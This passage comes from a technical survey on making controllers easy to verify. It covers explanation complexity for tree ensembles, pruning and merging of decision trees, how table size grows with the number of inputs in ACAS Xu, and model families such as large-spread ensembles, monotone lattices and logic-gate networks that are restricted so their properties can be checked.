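Bassan and colleagues show that all five questions stay hard for ensembles even if every tree is smaller than some fixed size. The proof by Kantchelian and colleagues illustrates how the difficulty comes from adding up the trees, even when each one is simple. It turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble whose trees have only four leaves each, and the ensemble's output is negative for every input exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

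Reducing the number of trees helps. An ensemble of k trees with m leaves each has at most m^k combinations of leaves. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to a million combinations, which a program can list in seconds. A hundred trees with four leaves each have a fifth as many leaves in total, but up to 4^100, or about 10^60, combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations matter.

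The advice has limits. In this theory, "tractable" means that the number of trees is fixed, and the computation may still take years, since five trees of 1,000 leaves each have up to 10^15 combinations of leaves. The result is also specific to trees. An ensemble of just two linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold, is already computationally hard to explain. People also can't read two trees of 1,000 leaves each, just as they can't read a hundred small ones.

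### Tests that a path didn't need

The path through a decision tree, read as an explanation, can include tests that made no difference to the decision. In the braking example, the path is "speed above 18 m/s, distance below 45 m". At 5 m, the speed is irrelevant because the tree also brakes there at low speed. Izza and colleagues study this problem, which they call explanation redundancy. Longer paths can contain more unneeded tests, so a drone's move may have depended on fewer than the 15 tests that led to it.

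A program can remove unneeded tests from a single tree's path by dropping one input at a time and checking whether the rest still determine the output. This is fast, and no input in the final set can be dropped, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose a tree first tests whether an obstacle is near and, if so, whether the vehicle is fast. It brakes if both are true, and otherwise only if a pedestrian alarm is on. When all three are true, the path tests only "near" and "fast", and the program can't drop either, even though the alarm alone is enough to make the tree brake.

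To be sure of finding the smallest explanation, a program has to consider sets of inputs that the path doesn't mention, and the number of sets doubles with each added input. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard even for a single tree. With six inputs there are only 64 sets to try, so the difficulty matters mainly for models with many inputs, such as Farooq and Iqbal's trees with 50 features.

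### Making trees smaller with a bounded loss

Many controllers come from a Markov decision process, as the ACAS Xu table does. A tree that copies every entry of such a controller can spend most of its tests on choices that hardly matter. Kinská and colleagues' tool, dtControl 2+ε, leaves those choices out. An engineer supplies a model of the system, an objective and an allowed loss ε, and the tool builds a tree in four steps:

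1. Compute the best possible controller and its value, such as the probability of reaching the goal.
2. Remove states where the choice makes no difference, for example because every action is equally good or because the controller never gets there. Also remove states where even the worst behaviour would cost less than ε.
3. Fit a tree to the remaining states, stopping early where one action dominates.
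4. If the tree has fewer than 50 nodes, try merging pairs of leaves. Compute the exact value of each merged tree, keep the merge that costs least, and repeat until the next merge would lose more than ε.

In one example, a robot crosses a hillside grid to reach a repair site and slides south 10 per cent of the time. A tree that copies the optimal controller has 33 nodes, and removing irrelevant states cuts it to 21 without any loss. If the probability of success is allowed to fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the rule becomes "go up to the top edge, then right to the edge, then down".

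Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmark problems. With no loss allowed, it produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 problems. It did so for 28 problems when allowed a loss of one in a million, and for 30 when allowed a loss of 0.01. Of those 30 trees, 18 had only one node.

Whether a loss of 0.01 is acceptable depends on the system. In the 2018 simulations, the ACAS Xu table had about 1.5 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. A loss of 0.01 would add 100 per 10,000, almost 70 times the table's rate, while a loss of one in a million would add less than 1 per cent to it. The guarantee also covers only the modelled system from its initial state. If a gust of wind puts the robot in a state it can't reach in the model, the tree still returns an action, even though it wasn't built to choose one for that state. If the tree returns an unavailable action, the controller picks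 one at random.

The largest reduction, from 171,373 nodes to one, was on an easy problem. The controller schedules five processes that share a resource, and the property is that one process eventually reaches a certain stage. This happens with probability 1 whatever the controller does, so the choices recorded in the large tree were arbitrary. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the tool can condense a complicated rule.

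### Merging branches without changing decisions

Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, preserve every decision of the original controller and save space by merging identical branches. Ordinary decision diagrams do this too, but they test binary digits, so a condition like "temperature at most 19" takes five tests, while a predicate decision diagram needs only one. The researchers fit a tree, collect its tests, put them in one fixed order and merge identical branches. They then delete contradictory branches, such as one that requires a temperature above 20 and at most 19.

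On 25 controllers, the diagrams had on average 16 per cent fewer tests than the trees. Much of this reduction comes from one controller for heating ten rooms, which shrank from 8,648 tests to 344. Without it, the average reduction is about 4 per cent. Nine of the diagrams were larger than the trees, because a fixed order can make a diagram repeat tests that a tree would skip. For the five-process scheduler, merging reduced the number of tests only from 85,685 to 72,192, since it had to preserve all the arbitrary choices.

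Chakraborty and colleagues argue that smaller diagrams are easier to understand, just as programs are easier to understand without duplicated code, but they did not test this on people. Merging may also make a diagram harder to follow. In a tree, only one path leads to each test, so a reader who follows it knows what is true at that point. In the diagram for the ten rooms, 211 of the 344 tests can be reached by more than one path, so the reader has to keep track of what is true on each.

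### Pruning trees copied from networks

Ringer and Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitate trained networks, then prune them. Their most successful method runs the tree in a simulator, counts the visits to each node and removes the least visited nodes. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the nodes and tries a smaller batch. The table shows some of the steps for a simulated spacecraft landing on the moon.

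| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 116 | 138 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that fitted quirks of the training data. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the rewards varied by about 90 to 160 points from run to run. On harder tasks, the trees did worse than the network before any pruning. On the half-cheetah task, the 1,024-leaf tree's average reward was 5,023, against 8,898 for the network.

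Removing rarely visited nodes is risky in a safety-critical system because those nodes may handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic recognize that some of them are crucial, so their method checks the reward after each step. But an emergency that occurs once in 10,000 runs will seldom come up in that check, and would barely change the average reward if it did. An engineer who prunes a tree therefore has to repeat the leaf-by-leaf proofs on the smaller tree.

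### Small trees on demand

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) study shields, which are tables that list the safe actions for each state and block a learning program from taking any others. A single tree for a whole shield is usually too large to be a useful explanation, partly because most states allow several actions. The researchers leave the shield as it is and generate small trees to explain parts of it.

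The explanation has three levels. Suppose a vehicle at position 3 approaches an object at position 7, and an operator wants to know why the shield prevents it from keeping its speed. The top-level tree sorts states by risk and classifies this one as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. A second tree, for critical states, shows that only braking is safe below 5 m. A third tree, of possible futures, shows that keeping the speed would bring the vehicle to position 5, where even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

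The shield still makes the decisions, so the small trees don't reduce performance. An operator can use them to question a particular refusal. Someone who wants to review the whole shield would have to read the trees for every group of states, or use a program to check the table.

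## How the number of inputs limits tables and trees

A lookup table has a cell for every combination of input values, so each additional input multiplies its size. A decision tree can skip inputs that don't matter, but it also grows quickly when a decision depends on many inputs at once.

A table with d inputs that each take k values has k^d cells. With four values per input, the braking table has 4² = 16 cells, a table with six inputs has 4,096, and one with 20 inputs has about a trillion.

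The ACAS Xu grid that Boniol and colleagues describe has six variables and 89.8 million states for each previous advisory. A second intruder would add five variables (its own τ, distance, direction, heading and speed), since only the ownship's speed is common to both intruders. These five variables have 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 = 7,483,320 combinations, so a table for two intruders would need about 6.7 × 10^14 states. With the same number of bytes per state, the five tables would grow from 4.7 GB to about 35 million GB. A single table for the 30 intruders that the system may have to handle would need about 10^207 states.

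Computing such a table is as hard as storing it, because dynamic programming has to compute every entry. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011) gives this as its reason for building on single-threat solutions instead.

### Scoring each intruder separately

ACAS Xu looks up each intruder in the same single-intruder table and then combines the scores, so 30 intruders need more lookups but no larger table. Julian and colleagues mention two ways to combine them. The software can add up each advisory's scores over all the intruders, or it can consider only the worst-case intruder. The two can disagree, as in this example with costs, where lower is better:

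| Advisory | Cost for intruder 1 | Cost for intruder 2 | Sum | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Left turn | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Right turn | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The right turn has the lower total cost, but the left turn has the lower worst-case cost. The table isn't enough to determine which is better, because each cost describes an encounter with one intruder. The 0 for a right turn assumes that the ownship can keep avoiding the first intruder optimally, but the second intruder may be in the way. If the intruders move independently, the true cost of an advisory is at least the larger of its two single-intruder costs, and it could be much higher.

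Neither method can produce an alert until at least one intruder would trigger one by itself. If "clear of conflict" has the lowest cost for each intruder alone, it also has the lowest sum and the lowest worst case. But an aircraft passing between two others may need to turn before either of them alone would justify it. Proofs about the single-intruder table don't cover this case, and a closed-loop proof for two intruders would have to cover the same enormous set of states that the separate lookups avoid.

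### Smooth functions and diagonal boundaries

The number of cells a table needs depends on how accurate its scores have to be. Suppose the table has d inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and that changing each input by at most h changes the score by at most L × h. With k cells along each input, every point is within 1/(2k) of the middle of its cell in each input. If each cell stores the score at its middle, the error is at most L/(2k). To guarantee an error of at most ε, the table needs k = L/(2ε) cells along each input, or (L/(2ε))^d cells in total.

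Placing the cells more cleverly doesn't always help. If the score is the average of the inputs, for example, L is 1 and the score varies within a box by the average length of the box's sides. One stored number can be within ε of the score everywhere in the box only if that average is at most 2ε, so the box's volume is at most (2ε)^d. Covering all the inputs therefore takes at least (1/2ε)^d boxes, exactly as many as the table has. For an error of 0.05, that means 100 boxes with two inputs, a million with six and 10^20 with 20. The same limit applies to decision trees that compare one input at a time with a threshold, because their leaves are boxes. A single unit of a neural network computes the average exactly, with one weight per input.

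Interpolating between grid points allows a smaller table, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With interpolation, a table with two grid values per input reproduces the average of the inputs exactly, but it needs 2^d entries for d inputs, or about a million for 20.

A model that stores only decisions needs precision only near the boundary between one action and another. For example, suppose the vehicle should brake when the distance in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second. For distances from 0 to 80 m and speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, this boundary is the diagonal of a rectangle, and a tree has to approximate it with steps. A leaf that contains a stretch of the diagonal also contains the whole small rectangle around that stretch. The correct action is "brake" in half of that small rectangle and "carry on" in the other half, so the leaf is wrong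 about at least half of it. With n leaves, the error is smallest when each leaf contains an equal stretch of the diagonal, and the tree is then wrong for 1/(2n) of all inputs. An error of 1 per cent takes 50 leaves, and 0.1 per cent takes 500.

With d inputs, the boundary between decisions is a surface with d − 1 dimensions. Approximating a sloping boundary to a precision of 1/k can take on the order of k^(d−1) boxes, so storing only the decisions lowers the exponent by about one compared with a full table of k^d entries. A tree that can test "distance minus twice the speed" needs only one test for the braking rule, but the engineer has to know which combination to provide.

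### Parity and irrelevant inputs

Parity is the worst case for a tree. The inputs are d yes/no values, and the output is whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one input changes the answer, so every path has to test all d inputs. This takes 2^d leaves, or about a million for 20 inputs. A decision diagram needs only 39 test nodes for the same 20 inputs, because after each input it merges all branches with an odd number of yeses so far, and all those with an even number. One layer of 20 ReLU units can also compute the function.

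Trees do much better than tables when most inputs are irrelevant. If a decision depends on three yes/no inputs out of 300, a tree needs at most eight leaves, while a table over all 300 would have about 10^90 cells. An engineer who knew which three mattered could build an eight-cell table, but a tree-learning algorithm can leave out the other 297 without being told which they are.

Training won't necessarily find the small tree, though. CART chooses one test at a time. If the output is the parity of the three relevant inputs, none of them helps predict it on its own, so CART has no basis for choosing them over the other 297. A program could try every group of three, about 4.5 million in all, but the number of groups rises steeply with the number of relevant inputs.

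### Explicit model predictive control

The same growth occurs in a different kind of table used in control engineering. Model predictive control uses a model of the system to predict its next few steps, finds the sequence of control actions that minimises a cost function within given limits, applies the first action and then repeats the process. The number of steps it looks ahead is called the horizon. Solving an optimisation problem at every step can be too slow for a small computer. If the model is linear and the cost function is quadratic, the best action is given by a linear formula within each of many regions of the state space. In explicit model predictive control, the engineer computes all the regions in advance, and the running software only finds the current region and applies its formula. The result is a lookup table whose cells have sloping sides and hold formulas instead of numbers.

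Each region corresponds to a set of limits that the best plan reaches, such as "full force in the first two steps". Each additional limit can double the number of possible sets, and longer horizons and additional state variables both add limits. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) describes a controller for two masses connected by springs, with four state variables and one force. Upper and lower limits on these five quantities make ten limits per step, or 70 over a horizon of seven steps, which allow about 10^21 sets. The finished controller has 2,317 regions, far fewer than the worst case, but storing them still takes 692 kB. A second controller, for a pendulum on a cart with a horizon of ten steps, has 1,638 regions.

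Karg and Lucia trained small neural networks to imitate both controllers and compared them with other approximations over 10,000 simulated runs. The settling time in the table is the average time to bring the system to rest, relative to the exact controller's time.

| Controller | Masses: memory | Masses: settling time | Pendulum: memory | Pendulum: settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regions | 691.9 kB | 1 | 444.7 kB | 1 |
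| Regions for a shorter horizon, with refitted formulas | 431.8 kB | 1.020 | 191.5 kB | 1.897 |
| Polynomial of degree 3 | 2.00 kB | 1.407 | 2.00 kB | 2.276 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 2.02 kB | 1.125 | 5.63 kB | 1.060 |
| Network with six hidden layers | 1.93 kB | 1.015 | 4.77 kB | 1.038 |

The deep networks take up 0.28 and 1.07 per cent of the exact controllers' memory. (Karg and Lucia give 0.23 per cent for the first, which doesn't match the sizes they report.) The network sizes count only the stored weights. On a microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory, the complete programs took 23.2 and 24.6 kB and ran in 1.6 and 3.8 milliseconds.

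Search trees speed up finding the current region by testing which side of a sloping plane the state is on. But the software that Karg and Lucia used could not build a tree for horizons of three steps or more, and for shorter horizons the trees saved only about a quarter of the memory.

The networks save memory because they only approximate the controller. Karg and Lucia prove that ReLU networks can also represent such a controller exactly, using two networks for each control action. Each network represents one of two simpler functions that together make up the controller, and it has one layer for each region of its function. If each function had as many regions as the controller for the masses, the two networks would take about 1.1 MB, more than storing the regions themselves.

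A network that only approximates the exact controller loses the exact controller's safety guarantee. If the model is right and the exact controller can keep the system within the limits now, its design ensures that it always can. For the masses, the network kept the system within the limits from 97.7 per cent as many starting states as the exact controller did, and for the pendulum from 95.1 per cent as many. Karg and Lucia then searched for smaller sets of starting states from which the networks caused no violations in simulation. For the masses, the set covers about 70 per cent of the exact controller's safe states. They conclude, with more than 99.9 per cent confidence, that a run starting there stays within the limits with a probability of at least 98.5 per cent. They still recommend a fallback for safety-critical uses.

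Karg and Lucia also describe a correction that would restore the guarantee. Before applying the network's action, the software changes it as little as possible so that the next state stays in a set from which the limits can always be kept. This works for any network, however badly trained, but the engineer first has to compute the set, which can be very difficult. In their experiments, they only capped the force, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results.

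### Why pixels defeat both forms

A small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and 2^784, or about 10^236, possible values. No table can cover them all, even with symmetry or a coarser grid.

A tree doesn't need to cover every combination, but its tests work poorly on images. A single pixel gives little information about what an image shows, because moving an obstacle one pixel to the left changes the values that many of the tests use. Lighting makes this worse, because an obstacle may be recognisable only by being darker than the road beside it. The comparison "pixel A is darker than pixel B" is a diagonal boundary, which a tree needs 50 leaves to get 99 per cent right, and recognising a shape can take many such comparisons at once. A convolutional neural network (the usual kind for images) compares neighbouring pixels with weighted sums and applies the same weights at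 every position.

Tree ensembles can work on pixels in easy cases, such as telling handwritten twos from sixes. But standard sets of handwritten digits centre each digit, so a given pixel has much the same meaning in every image. This isn't true of images from a camera on a moving vehicle.

### Removing inputs

Splitting a table reduces the total number of entries only if the numbers of values for some inputs are then added rather than multiplied. According to Christensen and colleagues, each of HorizontalCAS's 40 networks has only 53,792 grid points to learn, but together they still cover all 2.15 million states.

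A more useful split separates horizontal from vertical motion. On the grids of the open systems, distance, direction and heading have 53,792 combinations, while relative altitude and the two vertical speeds have 98,865. A table over all six would have 5.3 billion states for each previous advisory. HorizontalCAS instead summarises the vertical situation in τ, which takes eight values, so it needs roughly 430,000 states, about 12,000 times fewer. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, also divided the problem into two with fewer dimensions so that the solution would fit in main memory.

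The saving depends on τ being a good summary. τ is a forecast, and it becomes wrong as soon as the intruder levels off or the ownship's vertical logic commands a climb. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the unmanned versions of ACAS X can issue horizontal and vertical advisories at the same time. Separate proofs about the two tables don't cover a turn combined with a climb.

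Symmetry can also remove inputs. Six numbers describe the positions and headings of two aircraft on a map, but moving or rotating the whole map doesn't change the danger, so distance, direction and relative heading are enough. At 40 values per input, using three inputs instead of six makes the table 64,000 times smaller. ACAS Xu already uses this reduction.

Other symmetries divide the table's size by a fixed number without removing any inputs. Left-right mirror symmetry halves the ACAS Xu table at best. In a joint table for 30 intruders, the order of the intruders doesn't matter, so ignoring it would cut the number of states from 10^207 to 10^175, a factor of about 10^32. Comparing entries in the finished table is an easy way to check whether a mirror symmetry is exact. If the two halves only nearly match, merging them changes some decisions, as origami compression did.

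### Extending a tree from small cases

Some systems are large only because they contain many copies of the same part, such as a communication protocol with hundreds of participants. For these systems, *1–2–3–Go!* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) avoids the large state space by computing the best decisions for a few small versions, fitting one decision tree to those decisions, and applying that tree to a version of any size.

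One of their examples is a chain of blocks, each with an entry position and an exit position. The right action at the entry is to move to the exit, and the right action at the exit is to leave the block. A table needs about 2k entries for k blocks because it lists the positions in each block separately. A tree can ignore the block number and test only whether the position is an entry, so the same tree is correct for three blocks or a million.

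Azeem and colleagues report that their trees mostly come close to the best possible result on standard benchmarks, though their method does less well on some models. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee near-optimal results for systems too large for exact methods. Simulation can estimate how well a tree performs on such a system, but showing that no better rule exists requires a claim about every possible rule.

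A safety engineer may accept a rule that isn't the best if its failure rate is low enough. But a decision tree learned from small cases can miss a condition that arises only in larger systems. Suppose a depot has five tracks, and the training cases have two, three and four trains. A track is always free in these cases, so the tree never learns to check whether one is, and a sixth train would have nowhere to go. Simulating the large system would expose this failure quickly, but it could easily miss a failure that needs a rare combination of events. Proving that no such failure exists would require analyzing the large state space that training on small cases was meant to avoid.

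### A network for perception and a checkable controller

An engineer can also let a neural network turn the image into a few measurements and let a table or tree make the decision. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues verified is an example of the second step, since it never received the screen image. Katz and colleagues describe a similar division in ACAS X, although its first stage need not contain a network. A surveillance and tracking module combines transponder replies, position broadcasts and other sensor data, and the decision logic receives only a weighted set of possible states.

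With this split, the engineer can calculate how much measurement error a whole property tolerates. The four-leaf braking tree has thresholds of 45 m and 18 m/s, and the property covers true distances below 40 m and true speeds above 20 m/s. The tree therefore satisfies the property as long as the measured distance is off by at most 5 m and the measured speed by at most 2 m/s. For a table, the engineer can do the same calculation by checking every cell that the measured values could fall into.

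Exact verification can't determine whether the perception network stays within these errors for all images. A solver needs a description of the inputs, and nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show an obstacle 35 m away. The solver can prove that small changes to one image don't alter the result much, but the next image may differ from it in every pixel. Katz and colleagues note that the cameras and radars used to detect aircraft without transponders can be difficult to model.

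The fallback is testing. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the network exceeds the error limits on fewer than one image in a million takes about three million independent test images without a failure. Consecutive camera frames aren't independent, because the same glare may hide the obstacle in all of them. A braking system that decides again every second may therefore repeat its mistake until it is too late. In the worst errors, the network misses the obstacle entirely, so the tree has no distance to compare with 45 m.

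The split is still useful because it limits what engineers have to test. An engineer who tests a single network that maps images to "brake" has to judge every decision. With separate stages, the engineer only has to measure errors in distance and speed, because the proof covers the tree's decisions.

### More inputs also make networks harder to prove

A neural network can store a rule with many inputs in little memory, but the rule is no easier to verify. A hypothetical set of networks for two intruders, with a separate network for each combination of the two intruders' τ values and the previous advisory, would have nine inputs per network instead of five. A solver that halves the range of each input four times would have to check about 69 billion boxes for each network, compared with about a million for each present network.

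Rounding the inputs and running the network on every grid point has the same problem as the number of inputs grows. This takes 12 minutes for the present tables, but would take 170 years with the second intruder's variables added. Christensen and colleagues also point out that verification scales badly with the size of the input space.

A solver might still prove a property that covers a small region, such as "both intruders are near and straight ahead", because most of the network's units would never switch there. But the network can't be compared with a reference table in every state, because nobody could compute the table. An engineer who needs a proof for all inputs therefore gains little by using a small network instead of the table, and has to reduce the number of inputs either way.

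## Models restricted so that they are easy to check

Engineers usually train a model for accuracy and then look for a way to prove things about it. They can instead choose a narrower family of models in which some properties can be checked with little computation, then train the most accurate model they can find in that family. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) call this verifiable learning in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. Each family makes only some properties easy to check, and restricting the model to some families reduces accuracy.

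### Tree ensembles with widely spaced thresholds

In the first section's sum of three small trees, adding up each tree's worst output raised a false alarm. One tree gives its worst output at 30 m and beyond and another below 25 m, so the two can't occur at the same distance.

Calzavara and colleagues rule out such conflicts by restricting the model to large-spread ensembles. If each input may change by at most k, an ensemble is large-spread when, for every input, thresholds in different trees are more than 2k apart. Each changed input stays within an interval of length 2k, so it can cross thresholds in at most one tree. The worst changes for different trees therefore involve different inputs and can all happen together.

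The three four-leaf trees used earlier to illustrate ensembles meet this condition for errors of up to 4 m and 2 m/s. Their distance thresholds (20, 30 and 60 m) are at least 10 m apart, and their speed thresholds (10, 15 and 25 m/s) are at least 5 m/s apart. At a measured 28 m and 24 m/s, the worst-case outputs are −1 for Tree 1, 1 for Tree 2 and 1 for Tree 3. Their sum is 1, so the vehicle brakes for any error within these limits. This is the exact worst case, because an obstacle at 31 m and a speed of 24 m/s produces the same sum. This check requires going through each tree only once, without combining leaves from different trees.

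### Votes, scores and shared budgets

In the 2023 study, each tree votes for one of two classes. The checker finds the smallest change to the input that flips each tree's vote, sorts these changes by size, and tests whether the smallest ones needed to flip a majority of the trees fit within the allowed limit. For an ensemble with m trees and N nodes in total, its running time grows in proportion to N + m log m. The same question is NP-complete for ordinary ensembles.

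The allowance can limit the change to each input, the total change over all inputs, or the number of inputs that change. With voting, the check is fast for all three. Every vote counts the same, so the most damaging change always flips the votes that use the least of the allowance.

Boosted trees add up scores, so how hard they are to check depends on how the allowed change to the inputs is limited. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each input has its own limit, the program can add up the worst reachable score in each tree, as in the braking example. If the limit is on the total change, each tree uses up some of it to add to the score, and finding the best combination is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. The proof starts from a list of whole numbers and asks whether some of them add up to exactly G. Each number has its own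 tree and input, and changing that input enough to add the number to the score uses up almost exactly that much of the limit. With a total limit of G, the score can reach G only if some of the numbers add up to G.

Dynamic programming, a standard technique for such packing problems, still works well when the item sizes are small whole numbers. Otherwise the program can round them. Rounding in the cautious direction may cause false alarms but never misses a harmful change.

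### Training large-spread ensembles

Calzavara and colleagues first considered training an ordinary random forest and keeping only compatible trees. Finding a compatible subset of a given size is NP-hard, and in their experiments no two trees were compatible, because the trees reused the same thresholds on the same important inputs. Their program therefore trains up to six times as many trees as it needs, adds the least conflicting tree at each step, and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. It can also give separate groups of trees separate inputs, which prevents conflicts between groups.

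The boosted version is simpler. Once a tree has used a threshold, the training program prevents later trees from using a threshold too close to it on the same input.

The table gives results for the largest change each study tested, with a separate limit on each input. The voting ensembles have 101 trees of depth 6. "Robust" means the answer is correct and no allowed change alters it. Some figures are ranges because Silva, the tool that checked the ordinary ensembles, ran out of time on some cases.

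| Task | Type | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two or six | voting | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| T-shirt or dress | voting | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | voting | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Spam | voting | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Digits, two or six | boosted | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| T-shirt or dress | boosted | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
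| Spam | boosted | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

The voting ensemble for spam loses nine points of accuracy and gains only one point of robustness. The boosted ensembles lose no accuracy here, and at most three points under the other kinds of allowance. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosting masks the effect of the restriction because each tree compensates for the weaknesses of earlier trees.

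Restricting a model so that it is easy to check often makes it more robust too. But training for robustness doesn't seem to make verification easier, since *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports that two kinds of robustly trained forest took as long to verify as ordinary ones.

### Verification times and their limits

Calzavara and colleagues checked a large-spread voting ensemble on the whole digit test set, about 4,200 images, in 129 seconds. The verifier Silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and could not resolve 190 images within the limit of 60 seconds and 64 GB per image. Raising the limit to ten minutes and 100 GB still left 168 unresolved.

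The speed advantage of large-spread ensembles may be smaller against a better tool than Silva. VoTE used a small fraction of Silva's memory in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's comparison, and neither large-spread study timed VoTE or Veritas. The advantage also depends on the task. On 500 clothing images, the check for boosted large-spread ensembles took 4 seconds, while Silva took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On the digits, the new check was slower, at 3 to 13 seconds compared with 1 to 4 for Silva. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, beyond the fact that some instances of an NP-hard problem are easy.

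The condition suits models with many inputs. If an input runs from 0 to 1 and may change by 0.015, its thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 trees can test that input. All the tasks above have at least 254 inputs. An ACAS Xu ensemble has five, so at most 170 trees in total could test an input, and the 200-tree ensembles that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained could not meet the condition at that tolerance.

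Checking a large region also still takes a lot of computation. The fast check covers only the neighbourhood of one input, but the rule "if near and fast, brake" applies to an area of 40 m by 20 m/s. With the tolerances of 4 m and 2 m/s, an engineer can cover that area with 25 neighbourhoods and check each one. With 20 inputs, dividing each range into only five parts would give about 95 trillion neighbourhoods.

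### Interpolated tables with built-in monotonicity

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input always moves the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. The braking score should rise with speed and fall with distance. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta et al., 2016) shows how to train interpolated tables that are guaranteed to be monotone.

Between grid points, the slope of the blended score in one input is a weighted average of the differences between neighbouring entries, with no negative weights. So if every entry is at least as high as its neighbour at the next lower speed, the score never falls as speed increases. For the 4-by-4 braking table, it takes 24 comparisons of neighbouring entries to establish the direction in which the score changes with each of the two inputs. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so the training program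 can enforce it while fitting the table. The program also learns a one-dimensional curve for each input, which rescales the input before the table is used.

Monotonicity also makes some other properties easier to check. Because the braking table interpolates between entries, the earlier check had to evaluate the corners of every piece of the near-and-fast region. In a monotone table, the lowest score in the region is at its farthest and slowest corner, 40 m and 20 m/s, so one evaluation is enough. The score there is −1, which means the property fails. That score is the average of four entries, so an engineer could add one more inequality requiring the average to be positive and retrain the table.

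Gupta and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the best existing methods in case studies with up to 16 inputs and hundreds of millions of training examples. The restriction reduces accuracy little where the true relationship is monotone, but wrongly assuming that it is monotone builds an error into the model. For example, the restriction can't apply to an aircraft's direction. Since −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, a score that never fell as the angle rose from −180 to 180 would have to be constant.

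When a system chooses among several advisories, its choice can switch back and forth as distance increases, even if every score rises with distance. Suppose that, at three increasing distances, "clear of conflict" scores 0, 4 and 5 and a left turn scores 1, 2 and 6. The highest-scoring advisory goes from left to clear and back to left. To prevent this, the engineer has to constrain the difference between the two scores, which is itself an interpolated table when both scores use the same grid.

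Later lattice models avoid the exponential growth of a single table by combining many small tables, each over a few inputs. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (2017) stacks layers of these tables with layers of rescaling curves and weighted sums. If every layer is monotone, the whole network is too, so no solver is needed to verify monotonicity. Checking a property that doesn't follow from monotonicity still requires a search, and stacking makes that search harder.

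### Networks made of logic gates

A logic-gate network replaces weighted sums with logic gates, the basic parts of digital circuits. Each gate takes two yes/no values and returns one, following one of 16 possible rules, such as "yes if exactly one is yes". The wiring between gates is chosen at random and never changes. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 rules, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. After training, each gate keeps a single rule.

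The network converts a measured distance of 37 m into yes/no answers to questions such as "at least 20 m?" and "at least 40 m?". Each class has a block of the final gates, and the network outputs the class whose block gives the most yeses. A class's confidence is its share of all the yeses. A program can write the whole network as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, which searches for yes/no values that make the formula true. The gates do no decimal arithmetic, so rounding can't make the deployed circuit behave differently from the formula used in the proof.

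*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check fairness over all inputs. Two people whose records differ only in a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, must get the same prediction whenever the confidence for one of them exceeds a threshold. The formula contains a copy of the network for each person, and the researchers searched for the lowest threshold at which this requirement holds. They tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk, with 7 to 16 features each.

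The search finished within eight hours for all networks except most of the larger ones for the German credit task, which has 16 features. The networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks in an earlier study of the same property, or more accurate, although one task needed more than 100 gates per layer to reach this accuracy. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce that study's running times and did not compare speeds, so their results show that checking these networks is feasible, but not that it is faster than checking an ordinary network of equal accuracy.

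Counting the yeses is the slowest part of solving. Enlarging the final layer raised the solving time substantially, while enlarging only the earlier layers raised it a little. But the larger final layer also gave better accuracy on the income task, 83.4 per cent against 82.6 per cent.

A similar check, of whether small changes to the numerical features alter the prediction, sometimes gave a guarantee that covered no inputs. On the income task, when each number could move by four or five steps, no input reached the lowest safe confidence threshold. Kresse and colleagues leave controllers for physical systems to future work.

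### ReLU networks with few undecided units

A unit is called unstable if it can be on for some inputs in the region a solver is checking and off for others, so the solver may have to split it. In the two-unit braking network, the distance unit is unstable in the near-and-fast region, but the speed unit is stable. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives a worst-case formula in which making ten units stable can cut the search by a factor of about a thousand.

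Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, train for this directly. For each unit, they compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its value before the max, over all allowed changes to a training image. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

−tanh(1 + u × l).

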